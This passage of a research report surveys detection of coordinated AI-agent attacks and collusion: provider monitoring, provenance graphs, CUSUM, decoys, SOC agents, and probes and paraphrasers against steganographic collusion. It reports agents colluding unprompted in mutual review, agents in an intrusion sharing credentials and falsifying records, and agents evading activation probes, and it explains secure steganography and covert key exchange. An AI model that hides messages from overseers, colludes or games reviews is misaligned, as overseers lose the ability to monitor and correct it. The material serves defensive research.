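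Companies could exchange information faster through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about distillation by Chinese competitors.

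The Frontier Model Forum's agreement on sharing information between its members is deliberately narrow. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to AI models or manipulate them. Members may share information about attackers and use it to improve detection, but the definition doesn't clearly cover agents that use a model normally to break into someone else's network. However, the category for dangerous capabilities includes offensive cyberattacks.

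The Forum also has to comply with competition law and protect its members' trade secrets. It warns that companies will share less if they fear legal liability, or if sharing automatically obliges them to report an incident to a regulator. The sharing it describes therefore falls far short of a joint stateful monitor, which would need to compare suspicious sessions within minutes. Moonshot, Alibaba and other makers of leading open-weight models are not members, although the Forum plans to include more companies.

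### Privacy

A monitor that compares users has to store parts of their sessions and show some of those parts to a reviewer. Clio normally limits this intrusion by removing personal details and discarding small groups of conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and can trace results back to individual accounts, but only a few authorised staff have access. Keeping the minimum would make it hard to find a coalition of 12 accounts, because Clio could discard its conversations along with other small groups.

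Even summaries carry some privacy risk. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries like those Clio produces. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) recommends that providers collect as little data as possible, control who can see it and limit how long they keep it.

These limits are sensible, but they help patient attackers, just as a company's deletion of its own logs does. A provider could keep the scores and account links for longer than the text, but reviewers would have less to read once the text was deleted. Some business customers have agreements that Anthropic will retain none of their data, and Clio excludes these customers. It might therefore entirely miss an attacker using a key stolen from one of them.

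### Security workers who look like attackers

Defenders ask models about the same flaws and tools as attackers do. *Clio* found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged several groups of programming questions related to security or networking. Hugging Face had a similar problem when commercial models refused to help analyse the log of an intrusion into its systems.

Comparing accounts can make this worse, because a penetration-testing team also has several people working on one target. In Khilar's experiments, harmless groups that ran a standard maths test from three or ten accounts set off one detector in 79 to 80% of weeks, about as often as real distillation did.

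Khilar also gives a limit that no improvement in the analysis can remove. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share *π* of weeks. A detector that catches the attackers with probability *p* must also flag that group with probability *p*, so its false-alarm rate is at least *πp*. If the provider tolerates a false-alarm rate of at most *α*, then

$$p \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

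If such a group appears in 20% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the provider can catch the attackers at most 5% of the time. To do better, it needs information from outside the sessions, such as proof that the target's owner authorised the test.

Identity checks and special access for approved security teams can provide some of this information. They also give attackers a reason to impersonate or compromise those teams, and Anthropic reports that criminals have already tried to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes. Users who are wrongly flagged should at least get a human review and a way to appeal, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* recommends.

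### Open-weight models

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any provider monitoring it. In an experiment by Brown and colleagues, the orchestrator used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that solved none of ten hard puzzles alone. With help from GPT-5.2, which a provider could monitor, it solved 37 to 40%. But GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model, solved 90% alone, and adding GPT-5.2 raised this to at most 100%. For those puzzles, an attacker with GLM-5 had almost no reason to use a monitored model.

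Monitoring still matters for tasks that only the best closed models can do. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so this protection probably lasts roughly that long for a given task. Defenders can use the time to fix the flaws that new models find, but they have to do so again with each generation of models.

Many people who use open-weight models rent access from a hosting company because large models need expensive hardware. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) counts such companies, including Together AI and OpenRouter, among the providers that can monitor for misuse. A stateful monitor could work there too, since it needs only the sessions, not control over the model's training. Attackers can avoid the hosts by using their own machines or hijacked cloud servers, although the owner of those servers may notice how much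 computing power a large model uses.

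## Detection inside the network under attack

When no AI company can see an attack, the victim has only its own records of logins, programs, files and connections. One machine can generate tens of millions of events a day, and an attack typically accounts for much less than 0.01% of them (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018, *HOLMES*). A defender can look for the attack's events by linking alerts, tracing which event caused which, or adding up weak signs over time.

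### Linking alerts

Alert correlation combines the warnings that a company's security tools already produce. Companies usually do this with a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which gathers logs and alerts in one place:

1. The system converts alerts from different tools into one format, with fields for the time, account, machine and network address.
2. It links alerts that share a value, such as the same machine, within a set period.
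3. It scores each linked group, usually giving a higher score to groups that cover several stages of an attack.
4. An analyst receives the group as one case.

In the backup example, the tools might report an administrator's login from a new machine on Monday, an unusual connection to the vault on Thursday and a deletion request three weeks later. Linking alerts by account would not connect these events, because each agent uses a different account. Linking them by the system they concern could connect all three, but only if the search covers about a month, which also brings in more harmless alerts. Milajerdi and colleagues judged that SIEM systems often lacked the precision to connect steps on different machines over weeks or months.

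*A Self-Organising Multi-Agent System For Decentralised Forensic Investigations* (Kendrick, Criado and colleagues, 2018) divides the investigation of suspicious events among small defensive programs. Each program monitors one service and assesses events from its own local view. If its findings meet certain conditions, another program can join the investigation. At the end, the programs' assessments are put to a vote. In simulations, the method cut the processing needed for each event by more than half and improved the detection rate by up to 20%.

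Correlation needs alerts to work with, though. If every step of an attack looks ordinary, the tools may not raise any.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph is built from system logs and shows which processes used which files, accounts or connections. *ProHunter* (2026) represents each event as a subject, an operation, an object and a time, such as a program reading a certain file at 10:14. Two events months apart stay connected in the graph if one led to the other, even if neither set off an alert.

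HOLMES, the system that Milajerdi and colleagues built, uses such a graph to find attacks in four steps:

1. It builds the graph from the logs of several machines.
2. It compares each event with rules for known attack methods. Most rules have a prerequisite. Reading a sensitive file, for instance, counts only if a path in the graph leads back to signs of a break-in.
3. It measures how strong each path is by the smallest number of programs an attacker would have had to compromise separately to control it. If a hijacked web server starts another program, that number is one. If the server writes to a log that an unrelated program later reads, the number is two, and HOLMES gives the link less weight.
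4. It joins the matches into a much smaller graph and raises an alarm if the graph's score reaches a threshold:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{7} S_i^{\,w_i} \ge \tau$$

Here *S*ᵢ is the severity of the worst match at stage *i* of the attack, and *w*ᵢ is a weight the company can choose. A stage without a match counts as 1. One test attack had severities of 6, 2, 8, 8, 1, 8 and 6. With every weight set to 1, it would score 36,864, while a harmless program that matched a single rule of severity 6 would score 6. HOLMES multiplies the severities, so the score rises steeply as it connects more stages.

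HOLMES found 86 suspicious steps in one five-day log of about three million events. It clearly separated attacks from normal activity in nine scenarios and in a two-week live trial where professional testers played the attackers.

Rules can miss new attack methods, so *UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector that learns what is normal for a system. The detector labels each item in the graph according to its surroundings, counts the labels and compresses the counts into a summary, which it compares with summaries from normal operation. Because the summary stays the same size however long the machine runs, the detector can take months of history into account with few computing resources.

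UNICORN gradually discounts old events, but not those on which recent activity depends. If an intruder returns after a long wait and uses a program left behind earlier, the old evidence counts again. UNICORN also stops learning before it goes into service, so an intruder can't slowly train it to accept an attack. Han and colleagues report 24% better precision (the share of alarms that are real) and 30% better accuracy than an earlier system. They assume that no intruder was present while UNICORN was learning.

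Causal links are less helpful against agents that coordinate outside the network. If two agents log in with different valid accounts and exchange messages through a server outside the company, the company's graph may contain no path between them until they access the same file or machine. In the backup example, this might not happen until the last step.

### Newer detectors on real data

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading provenance detectors on data from two commercial security services with about 15,000 users in total. The data included two real attacks. In one, the attacker hijacked servers to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, the intruder had been stealing information since before the company installed any detector. The detectors' average AUC was 0.61 for the mining attack and 0.57 for the theft, little better than the 0.5 expected from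 random guessing.

One detector, NodLink, did much better, with 0.92 and 0.94. It caught the theft even though its examples of normal behaviour included the intruder's activity, because that activity was still rare. But it raised 39,830 false alarms from a single server on the first day of the mining attack. The detectors' average AUC fell by about 27% when Xiao and colleagues trained them on one machine and tested them on another.

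Published results can look much better than this, partly because of how researchers count detections. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited nine provenance detectors. One of them, ThreaTrace, had a reported precision of 0.938 on a standard dataset, but only seven of its 994 alarms concerned items labelled as part of an attack. The published method gives credit for labelled items within two links of an alarm, so it counted 12,847 items as found. The 0.938 is therefore not the share of alarms that were real, though an alarm close to an attack may still help an analyst.

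Moon and colleagues also found four detectors whose developers had used the test's answers to choose a model or threshold. Without those answers, the scores of two leading detectors, Orthrus and Velox, fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Velox, which uses a simple linear model, still scored perfectly on one dataset with one way of describing files and programs, but averaged 0.18 on the same dataset with another. The audit did not cover correlation between machines, which matters most against a coalition.

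Intruders who use a system's own tools cause a similar problem for detectors that read commands. *SENTINEL* (2026) tested detectors on documented commands of Volt Typhoon, the group that kept access to US infrastructure for years. Two standard classifiers were about 99% accurate in validation but caught only 50% and 58% of the group's commands. SENTINEL's own detector caught 94%, though it also flagged 10% of harmless commands.

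### Adding up evidence over time

A sequential test updates its evidence with each new observation and raises an alarm when it has enough. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. If *x*ₜ is the suspicion score for day *t*, the rule is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + x_t - \kappa), \qquad \text{alarm when } C_t \ge h$$

The allowance κ is slightly more than a normal day contributes, so the sum tends to fall back to zero during harmless activity. Because the sum never falls below zero, a long harmless period doesn't offset what a later attack adds.

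In this invented run, the scores come from all activity around the backup system. They average 0 on normal days, κ is 0.5 and *h* is 4:

| Day | Score | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 − 0.4 − 0.5, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2.2 + 0.2 − 0.5 | 1.9 |
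| 7 | 1.5 | 1.9 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.9 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 4.2, alarm |

A detector that judged each day separately with a threshold of 3 would have stayed silent throughout.

If an attack raises the average score to *μ*, the sum grows by about *μ* − κ a day, and the alarm comes after roughly *h*/(*μ* − κ) days. That is four days for an average of 1.5, but 40 days for an average of 0.6. If the average is below 0.5, the sum keeps returning to zero and an alarm can occur only by chance. A lower κ would catch weaker attacks but cause more false alarms.

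Attackers can also erase evidence by waiting. A sum of 3 falls to zero after six average days, so a coalition that pauses for a month between steps begins each step with the sum at zero. The defender can prevent this by updating the sum only when a suspected group acts, but must then know which accounts belong to the group.

### A test with up to 10,000 identities

Tavakkoli and colleagues tested two versions of CUSUM and several other detectors in their SwarmReconGuard experiment. They built an imitation of a city's online service that revealed small pieces of information, such as whether a ticket number existed. The detectors saw only the requests and responses. The 11 behaviours fell into three groups:

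| Group | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Heavy use of popular pages; legitimate use of a diagnostic page; broad browsing; bulk processing |
| Attacks used in training | Independent exploration; exploration divided among the group |
| Attacks kept for the test | Divided exploration without the diagnostic page; with each identity's habits matched to ordinary use; mixed with popular pages; slowed down; or by a fifth of an otherwise harmless population |

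Tavakkoli and colleagues ran each behaviour ten times at each of four sizes (10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 identities), for a total of 440 test runs. Each identity sent three requests, for a total of about 3.7 million. They had set the alarm thresholds on 299 separate harmless runs, aiming for a false alarm in at most 1% of them.

| Detector | Trained attacks caught | New attacks caught | All attacks caught | False-positive rate |
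|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with learned patterns | 100% | 3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Weighted score for systematic exploration | 93.8% | 7.5% | 32.1% | 0.6% |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 36.1% | 1.25% |
| Hybrid CUSUM | 48.8% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 0.6% |

CUSUM caught far more of the new attacks than the first detector did because it could add up signs that were too weak to matter in any one batch of requests. It still missed almost four-fifths of the attacks. It also wrongly flagged two of 160 harmless runs, a false-positive rate of 1.25%. With so few false positives, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

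The hybrid version keeps a running total of the average of three scores. One score, based on a graph of which identities requested what, made detection worse. When Tavakkoli and colleagues removed it from the version without CUSUM, recall rose from 8% to 29%.

| Identities | CUSUM | Hybrid CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| 10,000 | 57.1% | 85.7% |

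The 85.7% in the bottom row is the experiment's best result for a large group, with no false alarms in 40 harmless runs of that size. A detector that raises false alarms in 7% of harmless runs would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 40. However, most known teams of attacking agents had a few dozen members or fewer, and neither version of CUSUM caught any group of ten. Those groups sent only 30 requests in all, and a real intrusion would leave more evidence.

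Because the identities were scripted programs, the experiment doesn't show how well these detectors would work against AI agents that share what they learn and change their approach after a refusal. Such agents might be harder to catch because they adapt, or easier because copies of one model behave similarly. The test also covered only information gathering on one service. The laboratory marked where each run began and ended, whereas a company would have to find the start of an attack in continuous traffic.

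### Decoys

A decoy is a false server, file or password that nobody needs for their work, like the unused account in the earlier example. Honest users seldom touch one, so decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem. Suppose 2% of attack sessions and one in ten million harmless sessions use a planted password. In a million sessions, 100 of them hostile, the company can expect two real alarms and 0.1 false ones, so about 95% of alarms are real. With the earlier detector, which had 20% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, 0.2% of alarms were real.

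A planted password can also help identify members of a coalition. If only one account has opened the file containing the password and a different account tries to log in with it, the two accounts are probably working together.

According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), researchers introduced decoys aimed at AI agents in late 2024. Early versions contained hidden instructions that made an attacking agent reveal itself or sabotage its own work, but developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. Newer decoys mostly rely on false information that looks useful.

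Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested ordinary decoys without hidden instructions. In two exploratory runs, an agent ignored every decoy because it found a real password first. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked password with a planted one and ran 60 sessions with a small model:

| Defence | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| None, real password exposed | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 |
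| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Leak closed and false password planted | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The decoy identified the attacker, but only closing the leak prevented the attack. The decoy's position also mattered, because the model had been told where to look and found the decoy there instead of the real password.

In another of Ghifiardi's tests, the system cut off three of five attacking agents 39 to 59 seconds after they received the bait, but the other two kept their access. Defenders facing a real coalition should therefore start searching for other members at the first alarm, because blocking one account may warn the rest.

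Honest AI agents can also trigger decoys, which makes the alarms less reliable. In one run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct password used the planted one instead and lost its access. If honest agents did this in one of every 10,000 sessions, the example above would produce about 100 false alarms for every two real ones. Ghifiardi recommends short, reversible responses, such as blocking the client for 15 minutes.

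*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses decoys to move attackers away from the real system. Before an attack, an AI model reads an application's source code and plans false pages and passwords. During the attack, a router watches for any client that uses these decoys or attacks a part of the application that the model marked as risky. It then sends that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

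| Attacker and tasks | Real system compromised without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 known flaws | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 flaws | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 runs behind the first zero were missing or invalid, but the decrease was still large. ARTEX's attacks often worked, but only on the copy, where they did no damage. On the known flaws, the router typically identified ARTEX after six requests and 27 seconds. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys, so its operator would have received false information.

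Roh and colleagues did not compare their method with blocking the same clients. Their router also had an easier task than it would in a real network, because all the attacker's requests came through a single known channel. Against a coalition, the router would have to link a new account to an attack it had already detected. Attackers may also learn to expect decoys. In *Rouxii* (2026), information about typical decoys raised an AI attacker's rate of correct identification from 19% to 97%.

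### Storage, analysts and time

Every method except decoys needs a long and fairly complete history of events. HOLMES stores its graph in less than 5 bytes per event, so a machine that logs ten million events a day would need up to 18 gigabytes a year, and 1,000 such machines up to 18 terabytes. The original logs take far more space, and investigators need them to check what happened.

Deleting old records harms a provenance graph more than a running total, because one missing link can break a path through the graph, while a total loses evidence gradually. If a path has five links and each has an 80% chance of still being in the logs, the whole path survives about a third of the time. Fixed-size summaries such as UNICORN's keep a sign that something was wrong, but an investigator can't recover the individual events from them.

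When a record is missing, others can sometimes fill the gap. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 56 intrusions and found that 70% of the attackers' actions each took at least two records to establish. But for 63% of the actions, more than one combination of records was enough. A company that can't afford to keep every record could therefore give priority to those that connect accounts, programs and machines, and store them in more than one place.

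Even with complete logs, analysts can investigate only a limited number of alerts. When Moon and colleagues replayed one dataset with a limit of ten alerts, the system discarded both alerts about the real attack because earlier ones had already filled the queue. Duplicate alerts add to the workload. Xiao and colleagues found that NodLink's 27,329 correct alerts in the mining attack concerned only 112 distinct files, programs and connections. When they grouped similar processes, NodLink's false-positive rate on a busy machine fell from about 25% to 10%, and analysts had two-thirds less to check.

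Some attacks are too fast for a test that needs eight days of evidence. Roh and colleagues cite intrusions with ARTEX that gained privileged access within hours of the first targeting. Such a test may still catch a coalition that waits for months, but to stop a fast attack, the company's systems have to respond without waiting for an analyst. In one trial, Ghifiardi's system blocked an attacker 0.3 seconds after it logged in to a decoy server, while another client completed all 100 of its requests.

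Whether a company can safely automate a response depends on the false-positive rate. Cutting off anyone who uses a planted password will rarely interrupt honest work, unless AI agents doing such work start using those passwords. But three of the detectors that Xiao and colleagues tested flagged more than 23% of harmless activity on a machine whose use changed daily. Automatically blocking that much harmless activity would do considerable damage. A company could instead use these weaker alarms to trigger smaller steps, such as requiring a second approval before anyone deletes a backup.

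### AI agents as defenders

AI agents could relieve the shortage of analysts. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that a language model matched the strongest competitor trained specifically for the task in a simulated network-defence contest. Results on real investigative work are more mixed.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,247 alerts from a four-day simulated attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs before dismissing each alert or passing it to an analyst. Each of the five standard designs dismissed at least 40.4% of the 225 alerts that belonged to the attack.

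Agents often treated an empty search result as proof that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when they returned at least one record. Asking an agent to review its own decisions made them worse overall. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, a third looks for contradictions and gaps, and the fourth decides or asks for more evidence. The fourth agent needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This design missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

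That false-positive rate, roughly 1.2%, is low enough to be useful. If a company had 10,000 alerts a day and ten were real, analysts would receive only about 127 of them. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the test came from two kinds of noisy web scanning, and all the alerts came from one simulated network. The test therefore shows that agents can sort obvious attack alerts from harmless ones, but provides little evidence about whether they can detect quiet intrusions.

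Wang and colleagues tested the harder task of reconstructing a whole intrusion. Agents received three leads, only one of them from the attack, and searched logs in which fewer than 0.07% of records belonged to it. On average, 11 models found enough evidence to prove 44.3% of the actions that could be proved from the logs, but cited enough in their reports to prove only 25%. The agents therefore often failed to cite evidence they had already retrieved, and a program that checked each report against the retrieved records might catch some of these omissions.

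The available logs also affected which actions the agents' reports supported. When agents had only records from individual machines, without network traffic, the share of supported actions fell by 1.6 percentage points. However, 35.5% of the actions they had supported with full logs lost that support, even though the remaining records could still prove them. Other actions gained support, which offset most of the loss. A single investigation could therefore miss parts of the attack that another would find, so companies may benefit from running several and combining the findings.

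An agent can also appear to investigate when it has only restated an alert and found no new evidence, which *SIR-Bench* (2026) calls "alert parroting". This is a particular risk with a staged attack, because each alert may be accurate but cover only one step. The agents in Tsegai's and Wang's tests also started from an alert or a lead. They can speed up an investigation, but something else has to detect the first sign of the attack.

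## Covert cooperation among an organisation's own agents

AI agents that investigate alerts need access to a company's logs and machines, and agents that write software or process payments need similar access. If several of them cooperated against the company, they would not need to break in, because the company has already given them valid accounts.

An outsider might subvert the agents, for example by planting instructions in a document they read, or the agents might pursue a goal that emerged in training. The logs may look the same in both cases, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that the remedies differ. Stricter control over who can instruct the agents helps against an outsider, whereas a goal from training may require changes to the training.

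### What the owner can see

An organisation can collect evidence about its own agents that an outside investigator usually lacks. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging the agents' messages to each other, their actions, and every time they read or change shared memory. These logs can supply the links that are missing when intruders coordinate on their own server. If the organisation runs the models on its own machines, it can also record their activations.

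An organisation knows which agents it deployed, but not which of them are cooperating against it. Even 20 agents can form over a million different groups.

Legitimate access also removes many of the usual warning signs, because the agents don't have to steal passwords and their owner wants them to work together. *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (Kitaoka, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor that read each agent separately flagged only 3.4% of successful attacks that people had planned for several agents, compared with 82.4% when a single agent did the whole task.

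### Messages with hidden content

Secret collusion is cooperation that agents hide from whoever oversees them. They may hide it using steganography, which conceals a message inside an ordinary one. Most sentences can be worded in several natural ways, and the choice of wording can carry information. If each sentence has two equally likely wordings, 20 sentences can encode any one of about a million messages. A coalition waiting for the last permission it needs might have to send only one bit, to signal that the permission is in place.

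A crude code leaves traces because it makes some wordings more common than they would otherwise be. In perfectly secure steganography, the hidden message looks random without the key and replaces some of the random choices a model makes anyway. Text with a hidden message then has exactly the same distribution as text without one, so no detector that uses only the text can do better than chance.

This result assumes that the sender can match the distribution of ordinary messages exactly, that the overseer reads the messages but doesn't change them, and that the agents share a secret key. The agents don't necessarily have to arrange this key in advance. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recount that in 2004 von Ahn and Hopper showed how two parties could agree on a key covertly using public-key infrastructure, a trusted system that links identities to encryption keys. Several proposals for governing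 AI agents would introduce such infrastructure, which agents could also use to authenticate their hidden messages. A 2026 scheme by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir works without this infrastructure.

Models have some of the skill needed to cooperate covertly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe experiments in which models with no training in steganography exchanged hidden messages while equally capable overseers monitored them, and larger models did this better. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), models with programming tools can also implement secure schemes.

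But even when agents' messages are undetectable, the resulting actions may still be detectable. Agents that secretly agree to erase the backups must still connect to the vault and delete the files. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore recommend methods for detecting the consequences of covert communication, and designs that limit the harm it can do.

### Rewriting the messages

An owner can break one of the assumptions by having another model paraphrase each message before it reaches the recipient. This keeps the meaning but changes the wording, which should remove any information carried by the choice of words.

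Paraphrasing can also damage honest work, because agents sometimes depend on exact wording. In a team that writes software, for example, a program can fail if a rewritten message changes the name of a file or function.

A better paraphraser might avoid some of this damage. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) measures hidden content by how much more a message helps its intended receiver than a monitor. A paraphraser trained to shrink this gap while preserving the receiver's performance did reduce it. But the experiment used a simple coin-flip task, so it is weak evidence about software teams.

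Paraphrasing also leaves some channels open, because a faithful paraphrase preserves which facts the sender chose to mention and normally the order of the messages. Rose and colleagues cite earlier work in which paraphrasing failed to stop hidden communication.

### Signals inside the models

Activations might reveal collusion that the messages conceal. Rose and colleagues train a probe, a simple classifier that converts an agent's activations into a score for how much they resemble a colluder's. They then combine the scores of the whole group. With four agents and scores ranked from highest to lowest, two of their five methods are

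$$S_{\text{peak}} = s_{[1]}, \qquad S_{\text{split}} = \frac{s_{[1]}+s_{[2]}}{2} - \frac{s_{[3]}+s_{[4]}}{2}$$

If four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.1 and −0.1, the peak is 2.1 and the split is 2.0. If the scores are instead 2.1, 0.1, 0 and −0.2, so that only one agent stands out, the peak is still 2.1 but the split falls to 1.2. The split is therefore better at picking out a pair, but it relies on the defender knowing how many agents are colluding.

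The NARCBench benchmark has three parts. The first is used to train the probes and contains 50 committee scenarios, each run with and without collusion. In the runs with collusion, two of the four agents have secret instructions to steer a vote. The second part contains 36 scenarios not used in training, of six kinds, such as code review and news writing. In the third, agents play blackjack, and one of them secretly passes the card count to a partner through its table talk.

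Every model tested reached an AUC of 1.00 on the committees, and the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00 on the blackjack games. A Claude model that read the blackjack transcripts caught only 11 of 20 colluding groups, even after being shown examples from the committees.

Accuracy fell sharply in the unfamiliar scenarios. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of colluding groups at a false-positive rate of 1%. This result is uncertain because the test had only 36 honest runs. No single method was best across all models and tasks.

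Some agents may exchange internal numbers directly instead of writing text. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) presents a monitor for this that looks for unusual internal states and estimates how much one agent's message changed another's action. In simulated auctions, the monitor reached a mean AUC of 0.993 when all the bidders used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. A company that buys agents from several suppliers will probably get results closer to the lower figure.

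### Told to collude or choosing to collude

In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instructions, whether or not the agent followed them. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused. A probe built by the NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUC 0.46).

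Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.00), but its AUC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions from the text the model was processing. They trained another probe only on agents that had all received the same instructions and could choose whether to join. Its AUC was still 0.73 without the instructions, so activations contain some information about the decision itself.

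The timing of the test matters too. NARCBench scores its committees after the vote, when simply checking whether anyone voted for the colluders' option gives an AUC of 0.99. The table shows what detectors caught before the vote, in 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 honest discussions:

| Detector | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Check of the votes | 0% |
| Original NARCBench probe | 7% |
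| Better of two language models reading the discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% |

In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the secret target in public before the vote, so a monitor that read only the public discussion had little to find.

The 86% figure is still useful if an outsider has subverted the agents, because the owner wants to know that malicious instructions have arrived even if some agents refuse them. In a live version, the alarm caught 93% of attempts, usually in the same round that the instructions arrived. The result is less informative about agents with a goal of their own, because they may have no such instructions.

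Mohsin and Rahman therefore trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights and gave them an ordinary prompt. The probe trained with refusers caught every group that contained these agents, but at the same threshold it flagged 21 to 28% of the groups without them. The probe trained on choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups that contained these agents. The owner could reset the first probe's threshold using honest traffic, but would need enough of it to measure a low false-positive rate.

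Agents that know about a probe may also try to evade it. When Mohsin and Rahman warned agents that a monitor was examining their internal states, the probe's recall fell from 87% to 71%. Also telling the colluding agents to avoid detection reduced it to 55%. Most of the loss came from a general fall in the probe's scores, which resetting the detection threshold can largely correct. Mohsin and Rahman did not test agents trained to defeat the probe.

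If collusion is rare, most alarms from the probe trained on choices would still be false. It makes its worst errors on agents that coordinate honestly in private, which is normal for a team.

### Evidence from many conversations

Rose and colleagues propose combining evidence over time. Each conversation gives a factor *E*ₜ, chosen so that its expected value is at most 1 if the agents are honest, whatever happened before. The monitor multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product is large enough:

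$$W_t = W_{t-1}E_t, \qquad W_0 = 1, \qquad \text{alarm when } W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The chance that honest agents ever set off the alarm is then at most *α*, however long the monitor runs. If *α* is 1%, the product must reach 100 to set off the alarm, so seven conversations that each double it would be enough.

Agents could weaken this test by behaving honestly at first. If months of ordinary work reduce the product to 0.01, the product must then double 14 times to reach 100. CUSUM avoids that problem because its sum can't fall below zero, but it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested their method at scale.

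Companies that rent closed models often can't see the models' activations. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) proposes a detector that instead uses agents' messages, tool calls and timing. It is designed for agents with different owners on shared infrastructure, where a monitor may see only some of the agents. Tool calls and timing help because a perfectly hidden message may still be followed by an unusual sequence of actions.

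### Cooperation that nobody asked for

In most of these experiments, researchers told the agents to collude, so the results don't show how often agents would do so unprompted. Rose and colleagues cite some evidence from commerce, a 2024 study by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They also cite work which found that badly designed training rewards can produce simple forms of steganography.

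Rose and colleagues also ran an experiment, based on a design by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents reviewed each other's work. A software fault prevented the agents from sending enough text for a proper check, but they sometimes approved the work anyway. The researchers counted collusion by at least one agent in 229 of 480 rounds, but the agents expressed it explicitly in only two of them. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some approvals may have been poor judgement rather than deliberate collusion.

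Probes trained on instructed collusion transferred badly to this experiment. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than chance on episodes released by Shi and colleagues, but a word-count classifier reached 0.89 because those agents discussed the collusion openly. The two studies used different episodes, and Rose and colleagues looked for admissions in the agents' justifications and reflections. An owner should therefore keep the whole conversation, not just the explanation an agent gives at the end.

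None of this amounts to a staged attack. Pricing agents and reviewers can cooperate by repeating one kind of decision, so they don't need to gather permissions or wait for a trigger condition. The closest case is the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents set up their own message board, divided the work and shared credentials without being told to. They used new access as soon as they got it, and METR found no attempt to deceive people when the agents falsified records. Those agents worked in short-lived environments, whereas a company may keep its own agents running for months, with lasting notes and permissions.

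## Limiting what a group of agents can do together

An organisation can limit in advance how much damage any group of its agents could do, even if it never finds out which of them are cooperating against it. The same limits apply to outsiders who have taken over the organisation's accounts.

### The case for limits

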